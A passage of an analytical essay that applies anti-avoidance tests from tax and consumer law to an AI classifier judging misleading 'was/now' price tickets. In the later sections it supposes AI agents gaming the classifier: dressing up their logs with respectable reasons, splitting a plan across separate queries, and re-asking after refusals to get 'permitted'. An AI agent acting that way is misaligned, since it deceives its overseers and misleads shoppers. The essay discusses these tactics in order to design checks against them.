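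The majority's approach in *Liberty Global* suggests a way to decide which steps belong together. Liberty Global conceded that it probably would not have taken the first three steps if it had not planned to take the fourth. Similarly, the enforcers could ask whether the shop would have created the $10 page if it could never print the ticket. Without such a limit, they could link any price rise to any later discount and treat ordinary pricing as a scheme.

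Some of the legal tests carry over better than others. The table applies them to the hidden page and to two other plans. In one, the shop shows a random one in twenty visitors a price of $10 for 43 days, to learn how many still buy, and then advertises "was $10, now $8" to everyone. In the other, described earlier, the shop charges everyone $10 for seven weeks because of a supplier's price increase, and then advertises "was $10, now $9".

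| Test | Hidden page | Price experiment | Supplier's increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 43 days at $10? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the $10 price meaningfully change what shoppers faced? | No | For one in twenty | Yes |
| Was there a substantial reason for it apart from the ticket? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Could anyone reasonably regard the ticket as fair? | No | Probably not | Yes |

The hidden page passes only the count of days. The experiment is more instructive because the shop had an honest reason for the $10 price, yet its ticket would still mislead most shoppers. The American test concerns the taxpayer's own position and purpose, whereas the "was" price rule exists to protect shoppers. A classifier for price tickets should therefore give more weight to what shoppers faced than to the shop's reasons. The Australian judges found tickets misleading even though rising supplier costs caused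 some of the price increases.

The British test is useful because it would catch the hidden page but not the seven-week ticket, since people could reasonably disagree about seven weeks. A group could reserve penalties for plans that fail this test and settle closer cases by telling the shop to change the ticket.

### What a model must know to judge purpose

The classifier first needs a purpose to apply, and the text of a rule may not supply one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models to judges, who also have to choose between readings that fit existing rules and cases equally well. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that rule-makers can't settle everything in advance because they don't know what situations will arise and haven't decided what they would want in situations they never imagined. The people who wrote the "was" price rule may never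 have considered a website that shows each visitor a different price.

Some rules also have no purpose beyond their wording that would help a classifier. In *Liberty Global*, both the majority and the dissent accepted that Congress can grant a tax benefit to transactions without any economic substance. For example, Congress created one type of company purely to reduce exporters' taxes. A classifier that refused the benefit because the company did no real business would defeat the law's purpose. Whoever writes the rule should therefore mark which provisions people may use solely for the benefit they grant, and give examples of conduct that meets the wording but should still fail.

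The classifier also needs facts from outside the query. For the hidden page, it would need every price the shop offered for the coffee, the number of visitors to each page, the sales at each price and any tickets planned for later. The description of a single ticket contains none of this. A standard form could include a field for the share of recent buyers who paid the old price, which here would be about 0.01 per cent.

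Evidence of the shop's reasons is harder to get. In *Patel*, the judges had years of emails. An AI agent may leave more evidence than a person, because its operator can store its instructions, rejected plans and queries. A log of the agent comparing sixteen ways to qualify for a "was" ticket at the lowest cost would resemble the sixteen versions of Project Soy. But if agents learn that enforcers read these records, they may record a respectable business reason, as scheme designers did after *Ramsay*.

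The judges in *Patel* could look beyond the emails and compare Patel's claims with what the businesses did. Patel claimed to distrust commercial insurers but kept buying from them. The retailer in the example claims its price was $10 but sells thousands of jars at $8. Like query logs, such conduct is harder to fake than an explanation.

The model might judge badly even when it has all the facts. The models that accepted broken tax schemes as arguably viable were given the relevant law and every step. A group should therefore test its classifier on complete schemes, including ones in which every step is lawful by itself, before letting it override a rule's wording.

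### Whether an earlier "permitted" should stand

Suppose the classifier has permitted the "was $10, now $8" ticket and an enforcer later discovers the hidden page. If the agent asked only about the number of days, the ruling does not protect it, because the agent left out a fact that the answer depended on. The agent is also unprotected if it planned all three steps together but asked about each one separately, because accurate rulings on the individual steps do not amount to a ruling on the plan.

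A retailer might also create a $10 page for business customers, get a ruling that the page is lawful, and think of the ticket only months later. That ruling should stand, since nothing was wrong with the page. But it didn't cover the ticket, so the retailer needs a new ruling that takes the page's few visitors into account.

The difficult case is when an agent disclosed everything, including the twelve visitors, and still received a ruling of "permitted". Under the rebuttable presumption described earlier, the retailer would at most have to refund shoppers and would pay no penalty.

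That arrangement suits a retailer that asked once and believed the answer. But it has the same weakness as Canada's old rule when an agent deliberately looks for mistakes. The agent keeps the money if nobody notices, and has to give up only that money if somebody does.

The group could therefore make the protection depend on how the agent got its answer. An agent that described the whole plan in its first query would escape the penalty, even if the classifier's answer was plainly wrong. An agent that got "permitted" only after several refusals of the same plan would have to show that it had changed the plan, not just the description. If it could not, it would face the same penalty as an agent that had never asked.
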